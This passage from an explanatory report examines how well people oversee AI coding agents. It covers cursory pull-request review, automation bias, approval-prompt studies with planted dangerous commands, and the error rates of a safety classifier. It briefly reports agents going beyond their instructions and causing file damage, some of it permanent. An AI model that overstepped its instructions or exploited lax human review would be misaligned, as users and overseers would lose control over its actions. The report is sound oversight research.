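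The number of pull requests that got a human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed reviews and handled the extra work by approving it or leaving it to software. Some may have read a change carefully and found nothing to say, but that wouldn't explain why the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

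Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the revert rate doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed, faults that developers repair with a new change, or code that will be hard to maintain. People may also notice fewer problems when fewer of them read the code.

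Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays steady, the number of reverts grows with volume. The researchers estimate that the typical developer's pull requests rose 1.8-fold overall, with reverts up 1.4-fold and bug fixes up 2.6-fold. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones from AI-written code. In their data, an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same developer.

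Open-source projects show similar signs of cursory review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review, though many may have been for easy tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading AI projects were producing more code with fewer human comments per line.

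Even so, people approve agents' code less readily than they approve permission prompts. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, note that agents' pull requests are reportedly merged less often than people's. A maintainer loses little by ignoring a stranger's change, whereas a user who declines a prompt holds up a task she wants done.

### Trusting the agent too much

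Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a review of earlier research, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects it to agents and distinguishes it from complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. Experienced developers, for example, may rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

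Automation bias can cause false approvals even when a reviewer has plenty of time. A patent examiner knows that the applicant wants a patent and may exaggerate, whereas an agent's user chose the tool, gave it the task and has probably seen it succeed many times. The Cigna doctors who could paste in a nurse's refusal are more like the agent's user, because they too began with an answer from a source they were used to accepting.

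Making people answerable for their decisions may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask AI researchers to explain selected pieces of work without AI help, and halt work that the researchers can't explain. Nobody has shown that such audits improve approvals.

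### Which findings carry over from older occupations?

Approving an agent's actions resembles several older kinds of review, but no single one matches it in every respect.

| Feature | When people supervise agents | Closest older case | Support for carrying the finding over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | Approve if nothing looks wrong | Patents, Utah search warrants | Good: most testers approved a dangerous command |
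| Effort of refusing | One click, but the user's own task stalls | Immigration officers who had to justify refusals | Analogy |
| Rarity of bad items | Probably rare | Breast screening | Suggestive |
| Reversibility | Depends on the action | Police searches, online videos | Good: reports include both permanent and repairable damage |
| Quotas | Rare for prompts, though employers may set output targets | Patent examiners | Analogy for prompts, some support for code review |
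| Feedback on errors | Quick if something visibly breaks | Radiologists' missed cancers | Suggestive |

Approving agent actions most closely matches the search model in its default outcome. In the model, a reviewer who approves unless she finds a fault makes more false approvals when she searches less, and the planted commands showed that many testers searched little. We don't know how much an extra ten seconds per prompt would help, because neither Anthropic nor Hossain and colleagues gave people different time limits.

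Dangerous actions are probably rare, so the prevalence effect should make people miss a larger share of them. Volunteers with the shortest description approved 55% of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers approved 86% when only one planted command appeared in a session. This difference fits the prediction, but the people, tasks and commands also differed. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary how often dangerous requests appear and keep everything else the same.

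When a user is unsure whether to approve an action, which mistake she should prefer to risk depends on how easily each can be undone. Among the file-system cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened afterwards, 31% of the damage was easy to repair, 29% took considerable effort and 40% was at least partly permanent. A wrong refusal usually does much less harm, because the agent can ask again or try another way. A user who can't tell whether an action could destroy something should therefore decline it, even if she expects it to be harmless.

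Users learn of some mistakes faster than asylum officers or radiologists do, for example when a program stops working. In preliminary research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people often decided whether to check further based on whether the result seemed to work, and failures prompted them to start checking again. Leaking a password causes no visible failure, so a user could approve many such mistakes without learning to be more careful.

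The evidence on quotas is harder to apply to agent approvals. Patent examiners grant more patents when a promotion cuts the time they get for each application, but an agent's user usually has no set time per approval prompt. She may still hurry to finish her own work. The software company's output target is closer to a quota, but it applied to the people writing code and affected reviewers only by giving them more code to review.

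### Fewer prompts, but not none

The case for fewer prompts is that software can already catch many dangerous actions that people miss. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans.

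Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the results from the planted commands, because users may choose different modes for different kinds of work and because a model graded the harm.

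The classifier does less well on mistakes from real work. In an earlier evaluation, it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the cases it missed, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The user is the best person to correct such mistakes because she knows what she meant to allow. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

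Other studies support keeping people involved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research in which agents performed better when a person could step in than when the agents worked alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and often missed some of what it did.

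People can also intervene at better moments than just before each command. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results afterwards. Discussing a plan lets a user correct a misunderstanding once, before it leads to dozens of approval requests.

Users can wait until the end of a task to review changes that are reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The system asks before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. Users may still skim a long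 list of changes at the end.

Organisations that keep some approval prompts can check whether the prompts work by planting harmless requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did. If each of 50 employees saw one planted request a week, their employer would have about 200 results a month, enough to notice if the share caught fell from 80% to 60%. Seeing dangerous-looking requests more often, with feedback, might also help employees catch real ones, much as extra targets helped the students searching for letters.
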